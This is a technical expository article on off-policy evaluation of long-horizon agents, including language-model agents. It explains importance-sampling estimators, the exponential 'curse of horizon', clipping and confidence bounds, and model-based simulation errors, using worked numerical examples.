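# Off-policy evaluation of long-horizon agents and the curse of horizon

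## What off-policy evaluation estimates, and from what data

Off-policy evaluation is a family of statistical methods for estimating how well a new decision-making rule would perform, using only records of what an older rule did. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies how to choose a sequence of actions to maximize total reward. Statisticians work on much the same problem in medicine, where doctors adjust a treatment as the patient responds. Uehara, Shi and Kallus (2022), in *A Review of Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning*, list healthcare, recommendation systems, education, dialogue systems and robotics as fields where experiments may be expensive, risky or unethical, so researchers have to evaluate a new rule on existing data first.

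A company might have thousands of logged runs of an AI agent that shops on websites for its customers, and want to know whether a new version it has built on a different language model would complete more orders. It could run the new version to find out, but every live run uses paid model calls and may have side effects that nobody can undo, as Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), which tests agents on long AI research and development tasks, reports a mean inference cost per task of $89.9 for Opus-4.7, $33.0 for GLM-5.2 and $16.5 for GPT-5.5. A hundred such tasks with Opus-4.7 cost about $9,000, and testing the next change to the agent means paying again. Li (2021), in *Estimating Long-term Rewards by Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, describes the operator's position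 as circular, because an agent must be evaluated before it is deployed, but evaluating it requires deploying it.

Using the logs, by comparison, requires no new data collection, but they record the old agent's behavior rather than the new one's. The average reward in the log estimates how well the old agent does, and no amount of extra logging turns it into an estimate for the new one, so off-policy evaluation has to correct for the difference between the two agents.

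### Policies, trajectories and value

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. At step t the environment is in some state s_t, the agent takes an action a_t, and the environment returns a reward r_t and moves to a new state s_{t+1}. The probabilities of the reward and the new state depend on the current state and action and on nothing earlier. (This is the Markov property. Some of the estimators in later sections need it badly.)

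A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of taking action a in state s. Running a policy once produces a trajectory, which is the sequence of states, actions and rewards. The horizon, T, is the number of decisions in that run. In Li's example of a programme to prevent conduct disorder in children, the state is the child's behaviour at the end of a semester, and the action is the number of home visits in the next semester. The programme lasts ten semesters, so T = 10. A drug trial with one dose and one outcome has T = 1.

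The value of a policy is its expected total reward:

v(π) = E_π[ r_1 + γ r_2 + γ² r_3 + … + γ^{T−1} r_T ]

The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 1 all rewards count equally, while with γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps later counts about a third as much. For discounted tasks with no natural end, Jiang and Li (2015) note in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* that a finite horizon on the order of 1/(1−γ) usually serves as an approximation, or roughly a hundred steps for γ = 0.99.

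Off-policy evaluation estimates v(π), the value of a target policy π, from n trajectories logged under another policy, the behaviour policy μ. *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Precup, Sutton and Singh, 2000) uses these names for the two policies.

Language-model agents fit this scheme, except that their policies depend on history. Liu and colleagues use the example of WebShop, a shopping environment in which the agent receives the current web page and its instructions, replies with text such as a search query or a click on the purchase button, and gets back the next page, a reward and a signal when the episode ends. The agent sees the page but not the full state behind it, and it acts on everything it has seen so far. Treating the whole history as the state restores the Markov property, as Uehara and colleagues do in their analysis, but two long runs then almost never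 pass through the same state.

### What the log has to contain

Even for a single decision, logged data contain the reward only for the action taken. When a website shows a visitor one advertisement, the log records whether the visitor clicked on it, but not whether the visitor would have clicked on a different one. If the new policy would have chosen differently, the log lacks the reward for that choice. In *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015) treat this as the central difficulty.

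Outcomes from other visitors in similar situations can stand in for the missing ones, provided that the old policy μ sometimes took the actions the new policy π would take. This condition, called overlap, formally requires μ(a|s) to be above zero wherever π(a|s) is above zero. Overlap is enough for an unbiased estimate, but it allows probabilities as low as one in a million, and a useful estimate needs the relevant actions to appear reasonably often in the data.

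Uehara and colleagues add two conditions from causal inference. The recorded reward must be the one that the recorded action would produce, regardless of what happened in other cases. The behaviour policy also must not have acted on information missing from the log. For example, if doctors give a stronger drug to patients who look unwell, and nobody records how the patients looked, the drug will seem worse than it is. Reweighting on the recorded variables cannot correct this bias. A software agent is less exposed to this problem if its operator stores everything the agent saw.

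Estimators based on weights also need the probability that μ gave to each action it took. An operator that controls the old system can record these probabilities as it runs, a practice that Dudík and colleagues call perfect logging. Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *OTROPE*, observe that users who reach a language model through a commercial interface often cannot obtain the probabilities of its responses. They also point out that the probability of a response is a product over its tokens (the word fragments a model emits one at a time), so small differences between two models compound over a long answer. *The Replay Gap* (2026) concludes that overlap is poor when actions are free text, because the old model assigns near-zero probability to most of what the new one would write.

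Jiang and Li stress that the target policy must also not depend on the data used to evaluate it. This requirement is easy to break by accident. A company that tunes its new agent on the logs has to hold some of them back for evaluation.

### Weighting a single decision

Fix one state and let m(a) be the mean reward of action a there. The value of the target policy is the sum of π(a|s) m(a) over the actions. Multiplying and dividing each term by μ(a|s) changes nothing:

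v(π) = Σ_a π(a|s) m(a) = Σ_a μ(a|s) × [π(a|s)/μ(a|s)] × m(a) = E_μ[ρ r]

Here ρ = π(a|s)/μ(a|s) is the importance weight of the logged action. The last expression is an average under the *behaviour* policy, and that is exactly the kind of average a log can supply. The estimator follows at once: multiply each logged reward by its weight, and take the mean,

v̂ = (1/n) Σ_i ρ_i r_i

This is inverse-propensity weighting, where "propensity" is the statistical term for μ(a|s). Dudík and colleagues trace the method to a 1952 paper by Horvitz and Thompson. An action that is more likely under the new policy than under the old one gets a weight above 1, to make up for appearing in the log less often than it would under the new policy.

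The following example will run through the later sections. An agent has two actions. The behaviour policy picks each with probability 0.5, and the target policy picks the first with probability 0.9. To have some rewards to work with, let the first action succeed 60% of the time and the second 20%, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. A log of 1,000 decisions in which every frequency comes out exactly as expected looks like this:

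| | First action | Second action | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under μ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Probability under π | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Weight ρ | 1.8 | 0.2 | |
| Times logged | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Successes | 300 | 100 | 400 |
| Successes × weight | 540 | 20 | 560 |

The plain average is 0.40, the value of the old policy. The weighted average is 0.56, which matches the new policy's value of 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.56.

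Real logs are not this neat, so the table alone does not prove that the estimator is unbiased. An estimator is unbiased if its average over all the logs that chance might have produced equals the true value. A log of one decision is enough to check this. With probability 0.3, the log records a success of the first action and the estimate is 1.8. With probability 0.1, it records a success of the second action and the estimate is 0.2. Otherwise the estimate is 0. The average is 0.3 × 1.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.56, which is the true value, although none of the three possible estimates is close to it.

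### Bias, variance and effective sample size

That last oddity is why we separate two kinds of error. The bias of an estimator is the difference between its average result and the truth. Its variance measures how widely individual results scatter around that average. The mean squared error, E[(v̂ − v(π))²], is the squared bias plus the variance, and it is the usual measure of accuracy in this field. *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Thomas and Brunskill, 2016) uses it and cites earlier papers that did the same.

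In the example, the bias is zero and the variance for one logged decision is 0.66, compared with 0.25 if we ran the target policy itself. With 1,000 decisions, the typical error is therefore about 0.026 from the log and 0.016 from a live trial, and for most purposes the larger error is worth accepting to avoid running the trial.

The estimate is biased when overlap fails. If the old policy had never taken the first action, the weighted average would converge to 0.02, and a larger log would only bring it closer to that wrong value. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Douglas, Persson and Provost, 2026) derives the general formula, in which the bias equals the reward that the new policy would earn from actions missing from the log. Low variance is not evidence of a good estimate. The paper describes a log made up entirely of actions that the new policy would never take, for which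 the estimate is always zero and so has no variance. In small samples, this useless estimate can have a lower mean squared error than an unbiased but noisy one.

The variance comes largely from the spread of the weights. Their mean is always 1 when overlap holds, so the quantity to watch is their mean square. In the example it is

E_μ[ρ²] = 0.5 × (1.8² + 0.2²) = 1.64

The mean squared weight rises as the two policies disagree more. Precup and colleagues tested their estimators on random problems with two actions, where the target policy chose the first action 80% of the time. The mean squared weight is 1.36 when the behaviour policy chooses each action half the time. It is 3.25 in their harder case, where the behaviour policy chooses the first action only 20% of the time.

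Effective sample size turns this into something easier to read: the number of equally weighted trajectories (here, single decisions) that would be as informative as the weighted ones. The standard formula is

ESS = (Σ_i w_i)² / Σ_i w_i²

where w_i is the importance weight of the i-th logged item. For large logs it comes to about n / E_μ[w²]. The 1,000 decisions in the table give 1,000² / 1,640, or about 610.

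The formula is convenient but can mislead. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, retrace its derivation and find a chain of approximations, some of which remove the rewards from the calculation altogether. The quantity of interest is the estimator's variance with live data divided by its variance with weighted data. For the estimator described above, that ratio makes the 1,000 logged decisions worth about 370 live ones, whereas the formula gives 610. The formula is much more accurate for the self-normalised variant, which divides by the sum of the weights instead of by n and has a small bias as a result; there the true figure is about 620. Elvira and colleagues raise another objection that matters more for long runs, which is that the formula can never return less than 1, however poor the data, and cannot detect an estimator whose variance is infinite.

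Most operators have to use the logs they already have, but an operator who knows that an evaluation is coming can choose a behaviour policy to suit it. Douglas and colleagues find that the best choice gives each action a probability proportional to π(a|s) times the square root of its mean reward. Data gathered this way give estimates at least as precise as data from running the target policy itself. In a simulation with 10,000 possible recommendations, where the target policy used only the best ten, 1,000 observations from a well-chosen behaviour policy matched 100,000 from uniform random choice.

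### Longer runs, and the alternative to weights

Suppose the agent now faces the same two actions at each of T steps, and each policy keeps its action probabilities from the one-step example. Step t has ratio ρ_t, equal to 1.8 or 0.2. The weight of the run up to step t is the cumulative ratio ρ_{1:t} = ρ_1 × ρ_2 × … × ρ_t. For T = 1, its mean square is the 1.64 computed above.

The direct method uses a model instead of weights. It fits a model of the rewards to the log, and for longer runs also a model of how states follow one another, then computes the reward the target policy would receive if the model were correct. For a single decision, this means estimating m(a) for each action and averaging the estimates using the probabilities of π. Because the method uses no ratios, its variance is usually much lower than with weights. It can also handle some gaps in the log if the model generalises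 correctly from the logged actions.

This estimate depends on the fitted model being right. If the model puts the success rate of the first action at 50% when it is really 60%, the estimate becomes 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.47 instead of 0.56. If the error arises because the model is too simple for the problem, more data of the same kind will not help. Dudík and colleagues add that the fitting procedure normally ignores the target policy, so the model may be most accurate in situations that the new policy would rarely meet. Jiang and Li object that the operator generally cannot tell from the data how large the bias is. A wrong model can show no sign of error, whereas weights that vary too much can usually be detected in the log.

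An evaluation from logs can fail because its weights vary too much or because its model is wrong. Longer trajectories make both problems worse, since the weights are products of per-step ratios, and a model's error at one step carries into its prediction of the next.

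## Weighting whole trajectories, 2000 to 2017, and why the variance grows exponentially

The one-step weight extends to a run of T decisions. Each logged run gets the probability of the whole run under the target policy, divided by its probability under the behaviour policy. It may look as if nobody could compute this, because both probabilities depend on how the environment responds to each action, and the operator usually does not know that. The unknown parts cancel, though. Under π, a trajectory τ has probability

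P_π(τ) = p(s_1) × π(a_1|s_1) × P(r_1, s_2|s_1, a_1) × π(a_2|s_2) × P(r_2, s_3|s_2, a_2) × …

Under μ the expression is the same, with μ in place of π. The starting state and the environment's responses contribute identical factors to both, so the ratio keeps only the action probabilities:

P_π(τ) / P_μ(τ) = Π_t π(a_t|s_t)/μ(a_t|s_t) = ρ_{1:T}

Let G be the total (discounted) reward of a run. Trajectory importance sampling multiplies each logged G by the weight of its run and takes the mean:

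v̂_IS = (1/n) Σ_i ρ_{1:T}^{(i)} G^{(i)}

With overlap, this estimator is unbiased for the same reason as in the one-step case. The derivation doesn't use the Markov property, so the estimator needs weaker assumptions than most others for long runs. If the agent acts on everything it has seen, the history replaces s_t in every factor, and the environment's responses still cancel. Guo, Thomas and Brunskill (2017), in *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, stress this robustness to hidden state, which they note is often present in real applications.

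### Two refinements from 2000

The reward at step 3 cannot depend on the action at step 10, yet the trajectory weight multiplies it by the ratio from step 10 anyway. Precup and colleagues removed the later ratios, which gives per-decision importance sampling:

v̂_PD = (1/n) Σ_i Σ_t γ^{t−1} ρ_{1:t}^{(i)} r_t^{(i)}

Dropping the ratios that come after a reward leaves the expected value unchanged, because each of those ratios averages one whatever happened before it. The old policy picks action a in state s with probability μ(a|s), so the average ratio is Σ_a μ(a|s) × π(a|s)/μ(a|s) = Σ_a π(a|s) = 1. Precup and colleagues proved that the per-decision estimator is unbiased and consistent, meaning that it converges to the true value as the log grows.

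Weighted importance sampling is the self-normalised estimator again, now with the weights of whole runs:

v̂_W = Σ_i ρ_{1:T}^{(i)} G^{(i)} / Σ_i ρ_{1:T}^{(i)}

A huge weight now appears in the denominator as well as the numerator, so the estimate can never leave the range of the logged returns. However, the estimator is biased. With a single logged run, the weight cancels and the estimate is just that run's return, which on average equals the value of the *old* policy. The bias shrinks as the log grows, and the estimator is consistent. In the random test problems of Precup and colleagues, it did much better than the plain version. A weighted version of the per-decision estimator did fairly poorly, which surprised them.

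### How fast the weights spread in the running example

Return to the agent with two actions, where μ picks each half the time and π picks the first 90% of the time. The agent faces the same choice at every step, so the ratios are independent and the mean square of their product is the product of their mean squares:

E_μ[ρ_{1:T}²] = 1.64^T

The table shows how this affects the log. It also includes a more cautious target policy that picks the first action 60% of the time, which gives ratios of 1.2 and 0.8 and a mean square of only 1.04. The columns on needed runs use the one-step approximation, n divided by the mean squared weight.

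| Horizon T | Mean squared weight, π = 0.9 | Logged runs needed for an effective sample size of 100 | Mean squared weight, π = 0.6 | Logged runs needed for an effective sample size of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 | 164 | 1.04 | 104 |
| 10 | 141 | 14,100 | 1.48 | 148 |
| 20 | 20,000 | 2 million | 2.19 | 219 |
| 50 | 5.5 × 10^10 | 5.5 × 10^12 | 7.1 | 710 |
| 100 | 3.1 × 10^21 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 50 | 5,000 |

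A log of 1,000 runs has an effective sample size of about 7 runs at T = 10 and a twentieth of a run at T = 20. An operator who computes the effective sample size from the log itself will not see it fall below 1, because that formula cannot return less than 1.

The same thing happens to the error of the estimate. With T = 20 and all rewards counted equally, the new policy is worth 20 × 0.56 = 11.2 and the old one 8. Five live runs of the new policy would estimate its value with a standard error of about 1. Getting the same standard error from the log takes about 2.9 million runs with trajectory weights and about 83,000 with per-decision weights. The per-decision estimator is clearly better here, but its variance still grows by a factor of 1.64 per step, because the last rewards are multiplied by almost the whole product of importance ratios.

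This exponential growth is the curse of horizon. It is slower when the two policies are closer at each step, which is why the right half of the table looks much milder. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) shows that if no one-step ratio exceeds C, the error of trajectory importance sampling is at most of order √(C^T/n), multiplied by the largest possible total reward. This bound stays manageable only when C is no more than about 1 + 1/T. For a hundred-step task, that limits the ratios to about 1.01, and longer tasks require the new policy to be even closer to the old one.

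For language models, the horizon can be the number of tokens. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026), a paper on training language models with slightly outdated data, notes that the product of ratios is sensitive to small shifts in the probability of each token. If two models agree so closely that the mean squared ratio per token is 1.001, the mean squared weight over a run of 10,000 tokens is still about 22,000, which is larger than in the running example at T = 20.

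### Why a typical weight goes to zero

The mean weight is exactly 1 at every horizon, but almost no individual weight is close to 1. In a long run, the old policy takes the first action, with ratio 1.8, about half the time and the second action, with ratio 0.2, the other half. A typical weight is therefore about (1.8 × 0.2)^{T/2} = 0.6^T, or 0.006 at T = 10 and 0.00004 at T = 20.

Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2020) proved this in general in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling*. Let c be the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, averaged over the states that the old policy visits. The T-th root of ρ_{1:T} converges to e^{−c} in any environment where the old policy's runs settle into a stable long-run pattern (Theorem 3). The weight therefore shrinks like e^{−cT},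 and both the weight and the weighted return go to zero with probability one (Corollary 1). In the running example c is 0.51, and e^{−0.51} is the 0.6 found above.

Since the mean weight has to stay at 1, a few very rare runs must have very large weights. At T = 20, these are the runs that take the first action at least 18 times, and a run that takes it exactly 18 times has a weight of 1,574. The new policy would produce a run with at least 18 first actions 68% of the time, but the old policy produces one only about once in 5,000 runs. Four out of five logs of 1,000 runs contain none of these runs, and in those logs the trajectory estimate averages about 3.4. The new policy actually earns 11.2 and the old one 8, so an operator who trusted the estimate would reject the better agent.

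In this example, the weighted estimator is much more accurate. It divides by the same low sum of weights, and its estimate will usually be within a couple of points of 11.2 because runs that resemble the new policy's behaviour earn similar rewards. In general, there is no guarantee that the runs will resemble that behaviour.

The variance overstates how many runs are needed, according to *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015). The paper shows that roughly e^L runs are necessary and sufficient, where L is the divergence taken in the other direction, averaged over what the *target* policy does, provided the logarithm of the weight does not fluctuate too much around L. It extends the result to self-normalised weights. One of its examples has the same form as the one here and gives about 1.44^T runs, or some 40 at T = 10, 1,600 at T = 20 and 100 million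 at T = 50. That is far fewer than the mean squared weight suggests (5.5 × 10^10 at T = 50), but the number still grows exponentially with T.

The same paper shows that the logged data may not reveal the problem. A common check is to estimate the variance from the weighted data and stop sampling once it looks small. Chatterjee and Diaconis tried this on what were in effect runs of 100 two-way choices, where one option had probability 0.5 under the old policy and 0.7 under the new one, and the right answer was known to be 1. The estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small up to a million samples, although the estimate had not converged. In a clearer example from *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the exact variance of the weight rises from 2.8 at 4 steps to 256 at 16 steps and 5.8 billion at 64. When the variance is estimated from 100,000 simulated episodes, it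 is lower at 64 steps than at 32, because the episodes that account for nearly all of the true variance are too rare to turn up.

Chatterjee and Diaconis suggest measuring the heaviest run's share of the total weight, averaged over repeated samples, and accepting the estimate only when this share is small, say below 0.01. This check detected the failure in their example, but they also construct a case in which it does not.

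### The general lower bound, and when per-decision weighting escapes it

The running example has independent steps and one state, so it could be a special case. Theorem 4 of Liu, Bacon and Brunskill shows that it is not. For a single logged run, once T is large enough,

Var(v̂_IS) ≥ (v(π)²/4) × e^{κT} − v(π)²

The positive constant κ grows with the square of the divergence c and depends on how regularly the old policy's runs revisit states. Using n runs divides the variance by n. The theorem assumes that every one-step ratio is finite and nonzero and that the environment meets some regularity conditions.

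To sketch the proof, let p be the probability that the weighted return exceeds half the true value v(π). Because the logarithm of the weight drifts downwards, p is exponentially small. The weighted return must still average v(π), and the runs below the threshold supply at most half of that, so the runs above it must have a mean of at least v(π)/(2p). Those runs therefore contribute at least p × (v(π)/(2p))² = v(π)²/(4p) to the mean square, which is exponentially large.

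Per-decision weighting has a similar variance bound, except that each step's term includes its own discounted reward. Corollary 2 of the same paper shows that the variance still grows exponentially if γ is close enough to 1 and the expected reward does not decay exponentially. An ordinary task with a steady reward meets the second condition. Corollary 3 shows that the variance grows no faster than T² if the largest one-step ratio times γ is at most 1. Rewards that decay fast enough have the same effect.

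In the running example the largest ratio is 1.8, so γ would have to be 0.56 or less. Another bound in the paper uses the mean squared ratio instead and relaxes this to 0.78. That is still a discount at which a reward ten steps away counts for 8% of its face value, so the task is hardly a long one any more. The cautious target policy is better placed, since it tolerates a γ of 0.98 and therefore an effective horizon of about fifty steps. Per-decision weighting thus escapes the curse when discounting has already shortened the task or when the two policies are close. (In some very short tasks it even has a higher variance than the plain estimator.)

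Per-decision weighting does not reduce the variance when the only reward comes at the end. Guo and colleagues used such a task for their worst-case results. The agent earns a reward of 1 only if it takes the first of two actions at every one of H steps. The old policy chooses at random and the new one always takes the first action, so the new policy's value is 1. A logged run succeeds with probability 1/2^H and then has weight 2^H, while every other run contributes zero. With n logged runs, the variance is (2^H − 1)/n for both per-decision and trajectory weights.

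Weighted importance sampling fails differently on this task. The estimate is 0 until the log contains a successful run, and then it is exactly 1, the correct value. Its variance is never large, but its bias stays near the maximum until n is on the order of 2^H. With 20 steps and 1,000 logged runs, the chance that the log contains a success is about one in a thousand. Otherwise, the estimate is 0 with no apparent uncertainty. An agent task scored only on its final outcome has the same structure, though it usually has more than one way to succeed.

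The log in the running example contains enough information to evaluate the policy, though there is some reason to doubt this of the log in Guo's task. Jiang and Xie make the same point with a similar one-state problem, where a moderately large log of random actions is intuitively enough to evaluate any policy, but importance sampling still needs exponentially many runs. In the running example, a thousand runs of 20 steps contain 20,000 decisions. Averaging the successes of each action over all these decisions, then combining the two averages in the proportions 0.9 and 0.1, estimates the value of 11.2 with a standard error of about 0.09. The per-decision estimator has a standard error of 9.1 on the same log. The simple average can pool all the data because every step of every run passes through the same state. Importance sampling in effect treats the task as a tree that branches at every action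 and never rejoins, because it ignores states, which is also why hidden state does not affect it.

### Removing ratios from the product

Guo and colleagues proposed two ways to reduce the variance by shortening the product.

The first uses options. An option, such as "go to the passenger" for a taxi, is a small policy that runs until some stopping condition is met. When the old and the new agent choose among the same options and differ only in how often they choose each, the steps inside an option have ratio 1, so only the choices between options affect the weight. If every option lasts at least J steps, the worst-case variance falls from order 2^H to order 2^{H/J}. If the agent in the running example made its 90–10 choice only once every four steps, a 20-step run would involve five choices and have a mean squared weight of 12 instead of 20,000.

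It also helps if the change is local. When a new version of a shopping agent differs from the old one only in how it fills in the payment form, the ratios at all other steps equal 1, so the variance grows with the number of steps spent on that form rather than the length of the whole trajectory. None of this introduces bias, but it requires both agents to be built from shared parts. Replacing the underlying language model would change the probabilities at every step.

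Some options allow a further reduction in variance. Guo and colleagues call an option stationary if the state in which it ends has the same distribution under both policies, even if the routes there differ. For example, a taxi that has just picked up a passenger is equally likely to be at any of the four pick-up points, whatever route it took. The operator can cut the run at that moment, weight the two parts separately and add the results. If the two policies have different state distributions at the cut, the estimate for the second part is biased.

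Their second remedy generalises this cut. Split the weight on a reward into an old part W_1 and a recent part W_2. Because W_1 has mean 1,

E[W_1 W_2 r] = E[W_2 r] + Cov(W_1, W_2 r)

Dropping the old ratios therefore introduces a bias equal in size to the covariance between the old ratios and the reward weighted by the recent ratios. If early actions don't affect later rewards, this covariance is zero and the old ratios only added variance. In the running example, each reward depends only on the action just taken, so we can drop all but the last ratio. With 1,000 runs of 20 steps, this reduces the standard error from 9.1 to about 0.12.

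The operator does not know the covariance, so Guo and colleagues' algorithm, incremental importance sampling, estimates it from the log. For each reward, the algorithm considers every possible number k of recent ratios, adds the square of the estimated covariance to the estimated variance, and keeps the k with the smallest total. Guo and colleagues were motivated by data such as diabetes treatment, where one day's blood sugar affects the next morning's but the days are nearly independent. With enough data, the algorithm chooses a k that introduces no bias.

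Incremental importance sampling can go badly wrong with little data, because it estimates the covariance from the same wildly varying weights that caused the problem. It can also do badly on tasks where early decisions matter most. Bossens and Thomas (2022), in *Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling*, tested a corridor in which the first move determines the final reward. On the longest version, incremental importance sampling had a mean squared error of 24, compared with 0.3 for plain trajectory weighting. An agent that misreads its instructions at the start and spends forty steps on the wrong task would be a similar case.

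Bossens and Thomas choose which ratios to drop by the state they come from rather than by their age. Most states in their corridor are what they call lift states, where the agent keeps moving in the same direction whatever action it takes. The ratios from these states carry no information about the reward, so the method sets those ratios to 1. The bound on the variance is then exponential only in the number of visits to the remaining states. This cut the error in the corridor from 0.3 to 0.003.

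The bias again equals a covariance, between the dropped ratios and the return weighted by the kept ratios. To decide which states to drop, the operator can run a covariance test on sets of states, or fit a model of the environment and drop the states where it predicts nearly the same future reward for every action. The second method takes less computation, but its bias depends on the quality of the model. The gain depends on how many states the task has where the choice of action is unimportant. In a taxi problem with an effective horizon of 1,000 steps, the state-based version lowered the error of weighted importance sampling by only about 3%.

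### Clipping, and lower bounds that hold with high confidence

Clipping is a cruder method that still computes the full product but replaces every weight above a threshold with the threshold. *Stable Asynchrony* lists clipping, along with truncating and masking extreme weights, among the methods that practical training systems often use even though they introduce bias.

Clipping can introduce a large bias on long runs. In the running example at T = 20 with 1,000 logged runs, clipping the weights at 100 reduces the standard error of the trajectory estimator from 54 to about 1.3. But it also reduces the average estimate from 11.2 to 2.8, because the runs it clips are the ones that look most like the new policy.

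However, if rewards cannot be negative, clipping can only lower the estimate on average. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) built on this. An operator deciding whether to deploy a new policy may not need its exact value, only a number that the value exceeds with 95% confidence. Such a lower bound remains valid when the estimate is too low on average. It also remains valid when overlap is missing, because leaving out runs that the old policy could never produce can only lower the estimate.

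Standard inequalities for the mean of a random variable give such bounds, but their width depends on the largest value the variable could take. Hoeffding's inequality subtracts b × √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) from the average of n values, where b is the largest possible value and 1 − δ is the confidence. For weighted returns, b grows like the largest one-step ratio to the power T. Thomas and colleagues illustrate this on mountain car, a standard control problem in which a car with a weak engine has to get up a hill. They limited runs to 20 steps and rescaled returns to lie between 0 and 1. The largest possible weighted return was about 10^9.4, although the largest among 100,000 logged runs was only about 316. The average was 0.191, and Hoeffding's inequality gave a 95% confidence lower bound of −5,831,000 on the value.

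Their own bound clips the weighted returns at a threshold, then applies a sharper inequality that uses the observed variance and the threshold instead of b. A low threshold lowers the mean too much, while a high one widens the margin, so they choose it using a twentieth of the data and compute the bound on the rest. On the same runs, the best threshold was around 100, and the guarantee rose to 0.154.

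They also tried it on a marketing problem, using a simulator fitted to data from a large company's website. The agent chose between two groups of advertisements on each of 20 visits. The old policy earned about 0.0765 clicks per user and the new one about 0.086. The method needed 2 million logged users to show with 95% confidence that the new policy was better, and even then its lower bound was only 0.077. A website with hundreds of thousands of visitors a day can collect that much data, but a hospital or a company whose agent costs tens of dollars per run can't.

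Clipping removes the bound's direct dependence on b, but the bound still depends on run length through the threshold. To preserve most of the value, the threshold must be about as high as the weight of a typical run under the new policy, which in the running example is 1,600 at T = 20 and 100 million at T = 50. At 95% confidence, one of the two terms that the bound subtracts is about 8.6 times the threshold divided by n. Bringing this term alone below 0.1, when returns range from 0 to 1, takes about 140,000 logged runs at T = 20 and more than 8 billion at T = 50.

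Later work has sought tighter bounds in two ways. *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting* (Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues, 2020) bases its bounds on the weighted estimator, for problems with a single decision. For longer runs, *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) describes the data requirements of exact bounds as prohibitive in fields such as robotics and instead uses the bootstrap, which recomputes the estimate on many random resamples of the log and estimates the uncertainty from the spread of the results. This needs less data, but the guarantee is only approximate. With importance weights, the interval can also be narrow and far too low on long runs. Every resample comes from the same log, so if the log contains none of the rare runs that carry most of the weight, no resample will contain them either.

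## Learned models and value functions: low variance, but bias that accumulates

The direct method does not multiply ratios, so it avoids the original form of the curse of horizon. For long runs, the operator can fit either a model of the environment, to use as a simulator, or a value function, which gives the expected future reward from each state without simulation. Both pool data from all the runs that pass through similar states, which keeps their variance low, but their bias can grow with the length of the run.

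### Simulating the new policy in a learned model

A model-based estimate takes the following steps:

1. From the logged steps (s, a, r, s′), fit a model P̂(s′|s, a) of the next state and a model R̂(s, a) of the reward.
2. Take a starting state from the log.
3. Draw an action from the target policy π.
4. Draw the next state from P̂ and read the reward from R̂.
5. Go back to step 3 with the predicted state, until the run has T decisions, and add up the rewards.
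6. Simulate many such runs and average their totals.

The procedure never uses the behaviour policy's action probabilities, so it works even if nobody recorded them. Simulated runs usually take little compute, so the operator can run enough of them to make the noise from step 6 as small as they like. The model's own error remains, and it builds up in step 5 because, from the second decision onwards, the model's input is its own earlier output.

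### The simulation lemma

In *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, Kearns and Singh (2002) show that the T-step return in a model is close to the real one if every transition probability is accurate enough. They needed this result, known as the simulation lemma, for an algorithm that explores an unknown environment and plans in a partial model of it. The required accuracy depends on the number of states, so this version is of little use when a state is a web page. Later versions measure the error of the whole predicted distribution at each step, which removes the dependence on the number of states.

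To derive the later version, let rewards lie between 0 and 1, with no discount, and suppose for now that the model gets the rewards exactly right. In every state, let the predicted distribution of the next state under π be within ε of the true one in total variation. This means that no event has a predicted probability more than ε away from its true probability. Write V_k(s) for the true expected reward over the next k decisions, V̂_k(s) for the model's version, and Pf for the average of a function f over the next state. Since V_k = R + PV_{k−1} and V̂_k = R + P̂V̂_{k−1},

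V_k − V̂_k = (P − P̂)V_{k−1} + P̂(V_{k−1} − V̂_{k−1})

The first term is the cost of mispredicting the next state once. V_{k−1} lies between 0 and k−1, so moving a probability of ε from one place to another changes its average by at most ε(k−1). The second term is the error already present with one decision fewer to go. Adding up from k = 1 to T gives

|V_T − V̂_T| ≤ ε × [0 + 1 + … + (T−1)] = εT(T−1)/2 ≈ εT²/2

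The bound grows with the square of T because there are T steps at which an error can occur, and each error can spoil all the rewards that follow, on average about half the run. With ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.45 out of a possible 10 at T = 10, which most operators could accept, but about 50 out of 100 at T = 100. Keeping the bound below a tenth of the maximum reward requires an ε of about 0.2/T, or 0.002 for a hundred-step task.

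Errors in the predicted rewards grow more slowly because each affects only its own step. The misjudged success rate that caused an error of 0.09 in the one-step example causes an error of 1.8 out of 11.2 at T = 20.

The quadratic bound cannot be right for very long runs, because it eventually exceeds the total reward. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace this to double counting. The standard proof lets the model misplace a fresh ε of probability at every step, even after it has misplaced all there is. They track the overlap between the real and the simulated state distributions instead, and show that at least a fraction 1 − ε of it survives each step. After t steps the overlap is still at least (1 − ε)^t, and the bound becomes

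|V_T − V̂_T| ≤ T − [1 − (1 − ε)^T]/ε

| Horizon T (maximum reward) | Simulation lemma, ε = 0.01 | Lobel and Parr, ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 49.5 | 36.6 |
| 1,000 | 4,995 | 900 |

Lobel and Parr construct a case that attains this bound, so improving it requires further assumptions. In the real environment, the agent stays in a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step, but in the model it moves with probability ε per step to a state that gives no reward and that it never leaves. A simulator of a shopping site would behave much like this model if it wrongly logged the customer out on 1% of page loads. Its next-page predictions would be 99% right, but it would value a hundred-step policy at about 63 instead of 100.

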